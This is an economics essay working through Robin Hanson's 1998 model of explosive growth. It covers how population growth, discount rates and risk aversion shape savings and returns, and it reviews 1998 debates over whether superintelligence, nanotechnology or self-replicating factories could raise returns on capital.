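| 0.85% | 28.5% | 46.7% | 48.9% |
| 3% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 5% | 70.0% | 53.0% | 51.0% |

Four percentage points of population growth greatly change the share of income people must save at today's returns, but change it by only about six percentage points at the returns explosive growth would need. Population growth therefore matters least under the conditions Hanson's claim is about.

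Hanson lists three requirements for very fast growth. None concerns population growth, and the last is that A(i/a) be far above p. He says such growth cannot happen when the population growth rate n equals p, but if a = 1, his last requirement almost guarantees it. In that case, the savings fraction and the return are exactly i/a and A(i/a), so growth per person is i × A(i/a) − p. If A(i/a) is far above p, this growth is fast unless investors keep very little of what their projects produce.

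The dividing line is p/a, so it depends on risk aversion. With p at 3%, it is 3% if a = 1 and 1.5% if a = 2, which is just above the population growth of 1998. Choosing a = 2 would also put the market return for 1995 at 7%. The savings fraction, s/i, would then be 3.4/7, or 49%, and its limit, 1/a, would be 50%. The world would have been at 97% of its savings limit with consumption per person growing at 2% a year. So a savings fraction can be close to its limit because population growth is close to p/a, even when growth is not fast.

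Hanson's warning holds in one kind of economy, where good projects run out. Suppose projects returning 66% can absorb up to 48% of capital, and no others are worth funding. With population growth of 0.85%, people invest 46.7% of capital and consumption per person grows at 30%. When population growth reaches 1.7%, they have funded every good project. At 2.8%, savers would accept much lower returns, but there is nothing more to fund. They compete for the existing projects, and the return on the last one falls to 10%, because Hanson's race to be first eliminates any return above the market rate. Growth in consumption per person drops from 30% to 2%.

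This economy fails Hanson's requirement that A(i/a) be high, since i/a is 50% and the good projects run out at 48%. It could grow explosively only because slow population growth kept savings just below that point. No one knows whether a real economy with very advanced technology would have such a sudden drop in its demand curve, or where the drop would be.

These comparisons assume that the demand curve does not shift when population growth changes. Hanson notes that A(s) will fall over time if the number of attractive investments grows more slowly than the economy. In the example with a constant return of 66%, an economy with 10% population growth expands by 40% a year. The number of good projects would then have to grow by 40% a year too, rather than the 31% that would be enough at today's population growth, and the supply of land cannot grow that fast. More people might find more projects,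 or they might crowd the existing ones. The four equations leave out both effects, and either could matter more than anything they include.

### Population growth in the 1998 discussion

In *Volume 2 of the JTH!*, Bostrom (1998) announced Hanson's paper online in June and invited comments from readers who felt competent to give them. Hanson replied to all three commenters, one of whom was Bostrom, but none of the comments or replies mentions population growth or solutions with s above i/a. Kathryn Aegis asked whether digital money might be the kind of technology Hanson had in mind, and he thought it far from sufficient by itself. Billy Brown objected that economic growth is a poor measure of human benefit, but later withdrew the objection and said he saw no reason to contest Hanson's conclusion about what a technology must do to cause growth.

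Bostrom came closest to questioning the equations. He suggested that after a singularity it might be impossible to enforce property rights, and that preferences might change too much for the model to apply. Hanson answered that a collapse of property rights would change some of the parameters, perhaps dramatically, but would not invalidate the model. A rise in population growth could likewise be treated as a change in parameters that leaves the model valid.

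Hanson himself raised population growth as a possible cause of fast economic growth in *Singularity: The Trendline Argument* (1998), posted to the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for future-technology enthusiasts. He wrote that economic growth is currently limited by how fast the labour force can grow, and that artificial intelligence or uploads (computer copies of human minds) would remove that limit. Growth would then depend on how quickly labour could become more productive, which might mean how quickly computer hardware improves. He called this his "best shot" at a theory and suggested that someone formalise it.

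Another member, Max Rasmussen, replied that workers' ability to learn seemed more important than their number. Hanson conceded the next day that smarter workers were contributing more to growth than larger populations were, but he was looking for something that could greatly change the growth rate. He did not think anyone knew how to make people learn much faster, but he thought a much faster-growing labour force was a real possibility.

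Two days later, in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998), Hanson announced a formal model in which growth could rise tenfold or more while consumption per mind fell as fast as computer prices. He does not return to the condition in his June paper in any of these posts. They are compatible with it because the appendix defines a singularity by growth in consumption per person, whereas the posts are about the whole economy, which can grow very fast while the average mind gets poorer.

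Hanson had also argued, in *Re: overpopulation - more* (1998), that once populations are physically able to grow fast enough, their maximum growth rate hardly matters, because other factors determine the actual rate. He was describing a Malthusian world, where population expands until it has absorbed the gains in income. In that world, economic conditions determine the population growth rate n, which is a fixed input in the June paper.

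### A worked example

Copied minds might multiply at rates no human population could reach, so it is worth following the equations well past 3%. Take an invented demand curve that falls in a straight line, A(s) = 1 − s. The best project pays 100% a year, and the return drops by one percentage point for each further percentage point of capital invested. With p = 3%, a = 1 and i = 50%, the equation A × (i − a × s) = p − a × n becomes

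(1 − s) × (0.5 − s) = 0.03 − n.

Multiplying out gives s² − 1.5s + 0.47 + n = 0, and the solutions are

s = 0.75 ± √(0.0925 − n).

At n = 1%, the square root is 0.287 and s is either 46.3% or 103.7%. Nobody can invest more than all their capital, so only 46.3% counts. The last project then pays 53.7%, the market return is 26.9%, and consumption per person grows at 23.9%. Other rates of population growth give the following solutions:

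| Population growth (n) | Savings fraction (s) | Total return (A) | Market return (r) | Growth per person (g) | Total growth (g + n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 46.3% | 53.7% | 26.9% | 23.9% | 24.9% |
| 3% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 22.0% | 25.0% |
| 5%, high-growth solution | 54.4% | 45.6% | 22.8% | 19.8% | 24.8% |
| 5%, low-growth solution | 95.6% | 4.4% | 2.2% | −0.8% | 4.2% |
| 7%, high-growth solution | 60.0% | 40.0% | 20.0% | 17.0% | 24.0% |
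| 7%, low-growth solution | 90.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 9.0% |
| 9%, high-growth solution | 70.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% | 12.0% | 21.0% |
| 9%, low-growth solution | 80.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 7.0% | 16.0% |
| 9.25% | 75.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 9.5% | 18.8% |
| Above 9.25% | none | – | – | – | – |

As population growth rises from 1% to 5%, growth per person on the high-growth solution falls from 23.9% to 19.8%, with no break at 3%. Near 3%, each extra point of population growth lowers growth per person by about one point, so total growth hardly changes. This is because, at a return of 50%, one more point of population growth requires about two more points of savings. Along this demand curve, two more points of savings lower the return by two points, and investors bear half of that drop.

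How much population growth lowers growth per person depends on the slope of the demand curve. Near n = p/a, if a 1% rise in savings lowers the return by x%, an extra percentage point of population growth lowers growth per person by x percentage points. Here x is zero for a flat demand curve and about one for the straight line above. It can be very large where good projects are running out, as in the economy with nothing to invest in beyond 48% of its capital.

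None of the growth rates in the table reaches 30%, because the invented technology is not productive enough. If every project paid twice as much, growth per person would be explosive, at 48.9% with population growth of 1%, 47.0% with 3% and 44.9% with 5%. Solutions would also exist for population growth of up to 15.5%.

In general, n can exceed p/a by at most the maximum of (s − i/a) × A(s) over savings fractions s between i/a and 1. For the original straight line, this maximum is 0.25 × 25%, or 6.25%, at s = 75%, which is why the solutions end at 9.25%. If an economy has no worthwhile projects beyond i/a, the equations have no solution with a positive return once population growth passes p/a.

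When there is no solution, growth need not be zero, but the economy cannot follow a path of steady growth. At n = 10%, an economy investing 75% of its capital would have total growth of 18.75% and growth per person of 8.75%. Savers would require a return of 11.75% but earn 12.5%. They would earn more than they require at any constant savings fraction, so none satisfies the savings rule.

### Why a second solution appears

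For slow population growth, the supply curve slopes up and the demand curve slopes down, so they cross only once. Above i/a the supply curve slopes down as well, and two falling curves may cross twice, touch or miss each other. At n = 5%, the supply curve is 2% / (s − 50%):

| Savings fraction | Return on the supply curve | Return on the demand curve |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 200% | 49% |
| 54.4% | 45.6% | 45.6% |
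| 60% | 20% | 40% |
| 75% | 8% | 25% |
| 90% | 5% | 10% |
| 95.6% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| 98% | 4.2% | 2% |

The supply curve starts far above the demand curve, drops below it at 54.4% and ends up above it again at 95.6%.

A downward-sloping supply curve needs explaining, since people usually offer less of something when its price falls. An extra point of total return adds i points to what investors earn. It also makes capital grow faster by s points, and savers who expect to be richer require another a × s points of return. When s is below i/a, earnings rise by more than the required return, so a higher total return makes investors more willing to save. When s is above i/a, the required return rises by more than earnings. A higher total return then makes investors less willing to save, because it brings so much growth that they would rather consume now. In this case, a higher savings fraction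 lowers the total return at which earnings match the required return.

The two solutions at n = 5% describe very different economies. In the high-growth one, people expect to be 20% richer next year, require a return of about 23%, and invest just over half of their capital. This leaves many good projects unfunded, so the return is high enough to produce the growth they expected.

In the low-growth economy, people expect to become slightly poorer each year, so they accept a return of 2.2%, below their discount rate, and invest nearly everything. That much investment uses up all but the worst projects, and the population grows faster than the capital, so this expectation also comes true. At n = 5.64%, consumption per person on the low-growth solution is constant, which is the Malthusian outcome. Whenever consumption per person is constant in Hanson's equations, the market return is p and the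 total return is p/i, here 6%, so total growth cannot exceed 6% however good the best projects are.

The answer to whether fast population growth prevents explosive growth therefore depends partly on which of the two solutions the economy reaches.

### Which solution the economy would reach

One reason to choose the high-growth solution is that it continues the familiar solution for slow population growth. As population growth rises from 1%, the savings fraction s in that solution moves from 46.3% through 50% to 54.4% without a jump. The low-growth solution first appears at s = 100%, just as population growth passes 3%. An economy that started with slow population growth would have to double its savings fraction to reach the low-growth solution.

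Whether it would do so depends on how savings change over time, which the four equations cannot describe because the accounting equation assumes that the savings fraction changes only slowly. Hanson justifies this assumption with his historical estimates, in which savings grew by about 0.3% a year and consumption per person by 2%. The assumption is reasonable for the past two centuries, but it cannot be used to determine how an economy would develop from a savings fraction between 54.4% and 95.6%.

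Answering this requires adding a rule for how savers adjust, and plausible rules give different answers. If population grows at 5% in the straight-line example and people invest 60% of their capital, the last project pays 40%, investors receive 20%, and capital grows at 24%, or 19% per person.

Suppose first that people expect consumption to keep rising as fast as capital per person does now. They then expect growth of 19% and require a return of 22%, but they are getting only 20%, so they save less and the savings fraction falls towards 54.4%. Savings fall towards 54.4% from any starting point between the two solutions, and rise towards it from below. If people behave like this, the economy returns to the high-growth solution after any moderate disturbance.

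Suppose instead that people plan ahead and follow the savings rule at every date. When the market return is 20%, they plan for consumption per person to grow at 17%, but capital per person is growing at 19%. If the output of consumer goods is proportional to the capital that makes them, consumption can grow more slowly than capital only if a shrinking share of capital makes consumer goods. The savings fraction therefore rises toward 95.6%, at first by 0.8 percentage points a year. If it starts below 54.4%, it falls instead, until people are consuming the capital itself. The economy stays on the high-growth solution only if the savings fraction starts at exactly 54.4%.

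With the same starting point, technology and preferences, one rule leads to growth of 19.8% per person and the other to a decline of 0.8%. Growth theorists normally assume that savers plan ahead and choose their initial consumption to avoid paths that make no sense for them. Theorists identify those paths by checking whether a saver's plan has a finite value, which depends on how the market return compares with total growth.

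## When a saver's plan has no finite value

Growth theorists usually model a saver as a family that lasts forever and plans for all its future members. The value of a plan is the sum, over all years, of the number of members alive, times the well-being of each, times a weight that shrinks at the discount rate p. If the family grows faster than p, the weighted number of members rises every year and the total may be infinite. Two very different plans can then both have infinite value, so comparing totals no longer identifies a best plan.

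Suppose the family grows by 5% a year, discounts the future at 3% and is saving for a party. If it waits a year, there will be 5% more guests, each counting for 3% less, so the party will be worth about 2% more. After 35 years, it will be worth twice as much. As long as the family's capital grows as fast as the family does, waiting another year always makes the party worth more, so the family never holds it.

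Tjalling Koopmans (1965), in *On the Concept of Optimal Economic Growth*, found this problem in an economy where capital has diminishing returns and technology does not improve. He showed that the lowest discount rate at which a best plan exists there equals the population growth rate, or p = n in Hanson's notation. If the population grows forever, a planner cannot give equal weight to everyone who will ever live. Koopmans concluded that an open-ended future "imposes mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought".

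Consumption per person eventually stops rising in that economy, but it can rise forever in Hanson's model. When it does, checking that the discount rate p exceeds the population growth rate n is no longer the right test of whether a saver's plan has a finite value.

### The finite-value condition

When *a* is not 1, a person who consumes c has well-being c^(1 − a) / (1 − a). If c grows at g, the size of that number changes at (1 − a) × g a year. The number of members grows at n and the weight on each shrinks at p, so the family's yearly contribution changes at

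n − p + (1 − a) × g.

The contributions add up to a finite total only if this rate is negative, so the condition is

p − n > (1 − a) × g.

With a = 1, well-being is the logarithm of c, which rises by the same amount every year. An exponentially shrinking weight eventually more than offsets this linear rise, so the condition for a finite value is p > n.

Adding n + a × g to both sides of the general condition gives p + a × g > g + n. By the savings rule the left side is the market return, so the condition becomes

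r > g + n.

In Hanson's model r = i × A and g + n = s × A. Dividing both by A leaves

s < i.

Families must therefore put a smaller share of capital into making capital than the share of the total return that investors keep.

The condition also makes a family's wealth finite. If consumption grows at g + n and is discounted at r, its present value is 1 / (r − g − n) years of today's consumption. With logarithmic utility, r = p + g, so the growth rate g cancels and the value becomes 1 / (p − n). If p is 3%, that is 47 years of consumption at today's population growth of 0.85%, 500 years at 2.8%, and infinitely many years at 3%.

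If r is below g + n, a family whose income grows with the economy can borrow, spend the money and never repay. At an interest rate of 22.8% and income growth of 24.8%, its debt shrinks by 2% a year relative to its income even if it pays nothing back. Whatever the family planned to consume, it could consume more. If r is above g + n, the family can never grow out of a debt, which is what makes it live within its means, although HET Website's *Population Growth*, a tutorial on growth theory, describes this case as odd too.

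### Which solutions survive

When a = 1, every second-branch solution fails the test, because that branch consists of savings fractions above i/a, which then equals i. The rates of 22.8% and 24.8% used above come from the high-growth solution in the earlier example with 5% population growth. So a form of Hanson's restriction still holds for logarithmic families who expect population to grow at a constant rate forever. Population growth must stay below the discount rate, though it can be arbitrarily close to it.

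The result is different with a = 2. Keep p = 3%, n = 5%, i = 50% and the same invented technology, A(s) = 1 − s. Hanson's equation A × (i − a × s) = p − a × n becomes

(1 − s) × (0.5 − 2s) = 0.03 − 0.10 = −0.07.

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

2s² − 2.5s + 0.57 = 0,

and therefore

s = (2.5 ± √(6.25 − 4.56)) / 4 = (2.5 ± 1.3) / 4.

The two solutions are s = 30% and s = 95%. Both exceed i/a, which is now 25%, so both belong to the second branch. The remaining figures follow from A = 1 − s, r = i × A and g = (r − p) / a.

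| Savings fraction (s) | Total return (A) | Market return (r) | Growth per person (g) | Total growth (g + n) | Finite value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 35% | 16% | 21% | Yes, since 35% > 21% |
| 95% | 5% | 2.5% | −0.25% | 4.75% | No, since 2.5% < 4.75% |

The condition rules out the stagnant solution but not the fast one. The fast solution's 16% growth is below the usual 30% threshold, but its growth per person would be 34.8% if every project paid twice as much.

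When a = 2, fast growth can keep the family's total well-being finite because each person's well-being, −1/c, approaches a ceiling of zero as consumption c rises. At 16% growth, each member's shortfall from that ceiling shrinks by 16% a year while the weighted number of members grows by 2%. The family's total shortfall therefore shrinks by 14% a year, and its sum over time is finite. If consumption stagnates, each member's shortfall stays the same and the growing number of members makes the sum infinite.

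The size of *a* therefore determines whether the condition sets a minimum or a maximum for growth:

| Risk aversion (a) | Allowed growth per person if n = 0.85% | Allowed growth per person if n = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | below 4.6% | below −4.3% |
| 1 | any | none |
| 1.1 | above −21.5% | above 20% |
| 2 | above −2.15% | above 2% |

A small change from Hanson's preferred value of a can determine whether a best plan exists. If population grows at 5% forever, families with logarithmic utility (a = 1) have no best plan at any growth rate, but families with a = 1.1 can have one even with growth of 30% per person.

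The first row is a problem for explosive growth even on the first branch. If *a* is 0.53, the average of Chow and colleagues' bond-market estimates, total growth of 30% requires a savings fraction of 81%, far above an *i* of 50%. At today's population growth, growth of 30% per person has a finite value only if *a* is above about 0.93. Barro faces the same problem in a model of government spending and growth, and assumes a technology productive enough for growth but "not so productive as to yield unbounded utility". In his simplest case, with no population growth and no spillovers, p = 3% and *a* = 0.53 would limit the return on capital to 6.4%, though there is no such limit if *a* is 1 or more.

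### Comparing plans whose totals are infinite

Plans can sometimes be compared even when their totals are infinite. In 1965, the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed comparing their running totals. One plan overtakes another if its running total is higher from some date onward, even if both totals go to infinity. Shiell (2005), in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, points out that this ranks only some pairs of plans. If the plan with the higher running total keeps changing forever, neither plan counts as better.

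If a family has logarithmic utility and its population growth rate n exceeds its discount rate p, no plan is best under the overtaking criterion. Under any plan, the family could save slightly more at the start so that every later member can consume 1% more. The sacrifice is finite, but the weighted number of people who benefit grows every year, so the new plan eventually overtakes the old one. The family can then improve the new plan in the same way.

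Shiell avoids Koopmans's paradox by forbidding any plan in which consumption ever falls. Families can then no longer save for a later splurge, because a splurge uses up capital and leaves the people after it poorer. With this rule, a best plan exists, in which consumption rises to the highest level the economy can sustain. The rule does not help in Hanson's model, which has no highest sustainable level. Saving more always allows later people to consume more without anyone after them having to consume less.

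A simpler reply is that no population grows at 5% forever. Suppose it grows at that rate for 100 years, to about 148 times its original size, and then stops. At the start of the boom, the wealth of a family with logarithmic utility is worth 566 years of its current consumption. That is far more than the 33 years' worth if population never grew, but it is finite, so a best plan exists.

Savers who know that the boom will end follow the high-growth solution for most of it. With a = 1 and the same technology, the only steady path after the boom that has a finite value has a savings fraction of 44.6%, and savings must reach that figure just as population growth stops. When savers plan ahead, savings drift away from 54.4%, so a path that starts above 54.4% never reaches 44.6%, and one that starts just below it falls very slowly at first. The right path therefore starts just below 54.4% and stays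 within half a percentage point of it until about 15 years before the boom ends. For more than 80 years, consumption per person grows at almost exactly 19.8%, the rate on the solution that fails the test if population growth is permanent.

So a long but temporary period of n above p rules out the low-growth solution but not the high-growth one. This calculation assumes that savers foresee the end of the boom and that the demand curve does not change for a century. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true, but the end date hardly affects what savers do while it is far off.

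### Counting people or counting averages

So far, the family has valued a year's well-being in proportion to the number of people who enjoy it. It could instead care only about well-being per head, as the economist David Cass assumed in 1965 for an economy with a growing population. That objective leads to a different savings rule.

If each of 100 members gives up one unit at a return of r, the family has 100 × (1 + r) units next year, but at 5% population growth it must divide them among 105 people. A family that counts people does not mind, since five more people benefit. A family that counts averages sees each member receive only (1 + r) / 1.05. It therefore requires a higher return to make the same sacrifice, and the savings rule becomes

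r = p + n + a × g.

Substituting i × A for r and s × A − n for g gives

A × (i − a × s) = p + (1 − a) × n.

With a = 1 the last term disappears, and

A = p / (i − s).

The solution no longer depends on population growth. It has no second branch, because a positive return requires s below i, which also satisfies the finite-value condition. With the technology A(s) = 1 − s, savings are 44.6% of capital and total growth is 24.7% a year at any rate of population growth. Each extra percentage point of population growth therefore lowers growth per person by exactly one point.

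| Population growth (n) | Growth per person if families count people | Growth per person if families count averages |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23.9% | 23.7% |
| 5% | 19.8%, but no finite value | 19.7% |
| 10% | no steady path | 14.7% |
| 20% | no steady path | 4.7% |

On this second view, nothing special happens when n exceeds p, but very fast population growth still lowers growth per person. If the marginal return on investment were 66% at every level of saving, growth per person at n = 20% would be 10%, compared with 30% for families that count people. The economy as a whole would still grow at 30%.

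For other values of *a*, the equation still includes population growth. In the example with a = 2 and n = 5%, the solution with a finite value gives growth per person of 14.4%, slightly less than the 16% for families that count people.

In 1970, Kenneth Arrow and Mordecai Kurz defended weighting each generation by its size. Their case is convincing, according to the HET Website. If the family discounts the future and also ignores the size of each generation, someone born later into a large generation receives less weight twice, once for living late and once for having many contemporaries. Nobody would accept the second penalty among people alive at the same time. For example, a government dividing food between a town of 1,000 and a town of 2,000 would not give both towns the same total weight. Shiell also prefers weighting by size, arguing that a benevolent planner cares more about people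 than about periods of time.

Using average well-being treats generations equally and avoids the infinite sums. Koopmans could drop discounting altogether only by comparing well-being per head, but avoiding infinite sums is a convenience and hardly a moral reason. What savers actually do matters more for a growth model, and a parent who has a fourth child may well not save a third more for the children's future. If savers give extra family members some weight but not full weight, the result lies between those for no weight and full weight. For example, if the family's weight on a year grows at half the rate of its numbers and a = 1, the dividing line between the branches moves from n = p to n = 2p, or 6%.

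### Savers who plan only for their own lives

Many people save for retirement and leave little behind. In overlapping-generations models, each person works when young, lives on savings when old, and plans no further. No one's plan involves an infinite sum, so the market return need not exceed total growth.

Suppose each half of adult life lasts 30 years, capital wears out in that time, and people have logarithmic utility with a discount rate of p = 3% a year. Well-being 30 years ahead then counts 41% as much as well-being now, and the young save 29% of their wages. If owners of capital receive a third of output, wages are two thirds and savings are 19.3% of output. A generation later, the capital bought with those savings earns a third of output. That would be 1.73 times the amount saved if output had not grown, and it rises in proportion to output. The return is therefore about 1.8 percentage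 points a year above total growth. If owners of capital receive only a fifth of output, wages and savings are larger shares of output, and the return is about 0.5 percentage points a year below total growth.

In this example, faster population growth raises the return and total growth equally. With other technologies or preferences, it can change which of the two is larger. Kuhle's *The Optimum Growth Rate for Population Reconsidered* studies such economies and finds that when fast population growth makes the growth path efficient and slow population growth makes it inefficient, some intermediate rate is always best.

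Inefficiency here means that everyone could gain from less saving. *The Phelps-Koopmans Theorem and Potential Optimality* states the classic result that if an economy permanently holds more capital than the amount that maximizes sustainable consumption, another path offers at least as much consumption at every date and more at some. For example, when investments pay 4% and total wages grow at 5%, workers would do better to support the old directly, and be supported when they are old themselves, than to save for their own retirement.

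In Hanson's model, the market return r can be below total growth without this kind of waste, because society's return on investment is A. Total growth is s × A, which is less than A whenever people consume anything. On the high-growth solution with a = 1 and n = 5%, investors earn 22.8% and the economy grows at 24.8%, but the last project yields 45.6% when gains to other people are included. Consuming more now would therefore take far more from later people than growth of 24.8% could make up.

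If real savers plan only for themselves, a return below g + n is no reason to discard a second-branch solution. But Hanson's equations would also need to change, because the savings rule would link r to the growth of one person's consumption over a lifetime. That growth can differ a good deal from the growth of average consumption when each generation starts with different wages from the last.

### Where the discount rate comes from

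Whether population growth, n, exceeds the discount rate, p, depends partly on how heavily savers discount the future. In *Why growth may stay slow*, Hanson (1998) wrote that savers supply capital at a nearly constant rate of 1% to 3% "for good evolutionary reasons". He argued from shared genes that the value of resources halves with each generation, which gives a yearly discount rate of 3.5% if a generation lasts 20 years and 2.3% if it lasts 30.

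Alan Rogers formalized the argument in 1994. In his model, a mother weighs using resources now against her daughter using them at the same age. The daughter's use counts for half as much because she shares half her mother's genes, and for even less if the population has grown, because one person is then a smaller part of it. Rogers arrived at a discount rate of about 2% a year when the population isn't growing, as was the case through most of human history.

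Robson and Szentes (2008), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, agree that relatedness matters but show that no particular rate follows from it. A 20-year-old could save for her newborn's twentieth birthday, and a 30-year-old for her newborn's thirtieth. The two transfers would require different interest rates, so no single rate can make both worthwhile at the margin. In their example, mothers make no transfers of Rogers's kind. The rate depends instead on how consumption affects survival at each age.

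Other evolutionary estimates are also low and imprecise. Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart linked the evolved discount rate to long-run population growth, and Collins's *Natural selection and saving* puts the resulting figure between zero and a few percent a year. Measured rates are typically above 10%, as Collins notes in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*. Collins's *Impatience and aggregate risk* describes how Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson explain part of the gap by risks that strike a whole population at once. If p were 10%, human population growth would be far below the limit, but the savings rule would put the market return for 1995 at 12%, more than twice the figure Hanson thought reasonable.

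In Rogers's calculation, if evolution had time to adjust preferences to a steadily growing population, it would add the population growth rate n to the discount rate p, so p would exceed n by 2 or 3 percentage points however fast the population grew. But human preferences evolved when population growth was near zero, so a sudden jump in n would leave p unchanged. On the evolutionary account, n can exceed p only through such a jump.

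Hanson's value for *a* has a similar origin. Hanson argued in 1997 that evolution should produce logarithmic risk aversion only toward dangers that affect the whole population together, and very little risk aversion toward private ones such as car accidents. Growth of the whole economy affects everyone together, so a = 1 is the relevant value. But the argument is about risk, and a person may dislike risk without minding much whether consumption comes now or later. It is therefore a weak basis for choosing exactly 1 when small differences in *a* change the answer.

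### Savers that evolution did not produce

The conclusion of Hanson's 1998 paper depends on future investors keeping roughly the preferences he ascribes to evolution. A year earlier, in *Evolved Preferences* (Hanson 1997), he had instead predicted very patient savers once people could pass on information by means other than sex. He drew on work by Lawrence Blume and David Easley, who found that selection among asexual investors favours logarithmic utility and the least possible discounting. He attributed the halving to sexual reproduction, not death, and thought the same analysis would apply to clones, immortals and designed offspring.

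In a reply that Hanson quotes, Peter McCluskey objected that DNA has always been able to reproduce asexually and evolved sex because it gives better adaptation. He saw no reason to expect a permanent change. Ideas that spread from mind to mind might also discount the future more heavily than genes do. Hanson suggested that if an idea has only a 10% chance of surviving in the next host, selection would make it discount by a factor of ten, compared with a factor of two for genes.

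Long-lived institutions also do not behave like patient investors at present. In his later essay *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson asks why nations, firms and religions do not save far more, given that returns have long exceeded growth. He leans toward the explanation that cultures have not yet found reliable ways to hold assets for the long term. A commenter attributed human impatience instead to aging, which leaves people with little use for wealth in the distant future. If that is right, savers who do not age would discount less whether or not they reproduce sexually.

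Market competition favours patience. Hanson (2003), in *Evolution of Beliefs and Preferences*, interpreted a newer result by Blume and Easley as suggesting that our descendants will not discount future consumption, although the result can fail where people cannot insure against every risk. But this selection is slow. Under the savings rule with a = 1, consumption grows 2 percentage points a year faster in a group that discounts at 1% than in a group that discounts at 3%. If the patient group starts with 1% of all consumption, it needs 230 years to reach half. Explosive growth could begin and end within that time, in which case savers' initial preferences would matter more than those that competition eventually selects.

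If savers were designed, their designers would choose their initial preferences, and neither a child's share of genes nor the length of a generation would limit that choice. Very patient savers would accept lower returns, but the finite-value condition would be harder to meet. With *p* near zero and *a* = 1, even today's population growth of 0.85% would be too fast to meet it for families that count every member. With *a* well above 1, or if they cared only about averages, savers could be just as patient and still meet the condition.

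## What superintelligence and nanotechnology do to the return on capital

Even patient savers need something worth investing in. For explosive growth, the return on the last project funded would have to rise from about 10% to about 66%, which would take a large upward shift in the capital demand curve. Enthusiasts most often propose that superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds products atom by atom) could cause this shift.

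### The worst project that still gets funded

Hanson judges a new technology by whether it raises the return on the worst project that still gets funded. To do that, it has to improve almost every kind of capital, because most projects need many kinds at once, including land, energy, raw materials, trained people, specialised machines, waste disposal, access to customers and permission from regulators. Any input that keeps lagging behind the rest becomes a bottleneck.

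Suppose the worst project costs 100 units of capital and yields 10 units a year. An invention that makes a fifth of its inputs free cuts the cost to 80 and raises the return from 10% to 12.5%. A return of 66% would require cutting the cost to about 15, so the invention would have to eliminate about 85% of the project's inputs.

In Hanson's example, free electricity generation would have only a minor effect on the economy at first, because most of what consumers pay covers delivery. Computer hardware was getting cheaper very quickly in 1998, but training people to understand both computers and the businesses using them was not. Time can also be a bottleneck, since many physical processes do not speed up when calculations do.

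Current spending on AI shows how much the return on a very good project can exceed the return on the worst one. The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital in 2025, and forecasters expect roughly twice that in 2026. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculate that a boom that multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7 would justify such spending. Even this enormous gain in one sector would raise the return on the worst project elsewhere, perhaps a warehouse or a bus route, only as far as AI made such projects cheaper to build and run.

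### The 1998 case for superintelligence and nanotechnology

In 1998 Bostrom argued that superintelligence and molecular manufacturing would each soon lead to the other. A superintelligence should be able to develop molecular manufacturing quickly. Molecular manufacturing would supply more computing hardware than a human-level mind needs, and he expected neural networks or similar methods to then produce such a mind within perhaps a few years. He called this last step an intuition and said the software might be very hard to develop.

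Bostrom did not discuss returns on capital, but his argument about combining superintelligence with nanotechnology is directly relevant to Hanson's test. He thought that with nanotechnology alone, designing complex machines would remain a huge task, and the technology would take several years to reach the point of making most goods. Superintelligence alone could change much quickly, but it could not rebuild the physical world in days. Each technology would therefore ease the other's main bottleneck, and together they would improve far more of a typical project's inputs than either could alone. Land and regulators' permission would still be scarce. Neural networks have since become highly capable without nanotechnology, so the relevant link now is from AI to physical production.

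Hanson was sceptical that intelligence alone would speed up growth. He wrote that year that smarter or faster minds make some kinds of production cheaper, which raises world output once but does not permanently raise its growth rate. Better computers had in effect been making engineers smarter for decades, yet hardware had improved at a steady pace because the engineers' tasks had become harder.

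That September, on the Extropians list, Hanson asked Eliezer Yudkowsky, then the list's main defender of explosive growth, to state his theory concisely or to name a historical process that resembled it. A day later Hanson quoted a passage from Yudkowsky's website that he considered the closest thing to a coherent argument he had seen. It runs as follows. Human researchers double the speed of computers every two years. Around 2035, computers match human minds and take over the research. They need two years for the next doubling, but then they think twice as fast, so the doubling after that takes one year, and the next takes six months. The times add up to

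2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years,

after which computing speed is infinite.

The argument assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought. If each one takes 1.5 times as much thought as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5, 1.125 years and so on, for a total of 8 years. If each takes twice as much as the last, every doubling takes two years, and if each takes more than twice as much, progress slows down because each doubling takes longer than the one before.

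Hanson replied that history does not fit the assumption. If all human thought drove hardware forward, hardware should have improved as the population grew, but for most of history it did not improve at all. If only the thought of hardware researchers counted, doubling their number next year should double the pace of progress, and he did not think anyone expected that. He had no figures on research staff and asked other members for some, so he was appealing to plausibility. Even if Yudkowsky was right about computers, he did not explain why infinite computing speed would lead to a high return on the worst project.

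### Factories that copy themselves

Self-replicating factories would affect the return on capital more directly. Imagine a factory that can build a copy of itself in a year from inputs that cost nothing. Capital at work on copying then doubles every year, which is a continuous growth rate of 69% (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by the copying time). That rate is the total return, A. Hanson's equations convert it into growth, here with his preferences, i at 50% and population growth of 0.85%:

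| Copying time | Total return (A) | Savings fraction (s) | Total growth (g + n) | Time for the economy to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 14% | 34% | 4.8% | 14.5 years |
| 1 year | 69% | 47% | 32.5% | 2.1 years |
| 3 months | 277% | 49% | 136% | 6 months |
| 1 month | 832% | 50% | 414% | 2 months |

When factories can copy themselves quickly, the economy's doubling time is about twice the copying time, because people use about half of all capital to make consumer goods. A copying time of about a year is just short enough for explosive growth.

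Hanson's *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios* describes five scenarios, each with more radical assumptions than the last. In the mildest, manufacturers can put some atoms where they want them, which lets them make better computers, sensors and medical implants. In the second, general-purpose manufacturing plants displace specialised ones, much as general-purpose computers displaced special-purpose signal processors. In the third, the plants are small and automatic enough to be placed in or near people's homes, which eliminates most of the cost of factory labour and of transporting products. In the fourth, they are so cheap that they usually sit idle, like home computers. In the most radical, a plant can copy itself in much less than a year. Hanson considers the conservative scenarios more likely.

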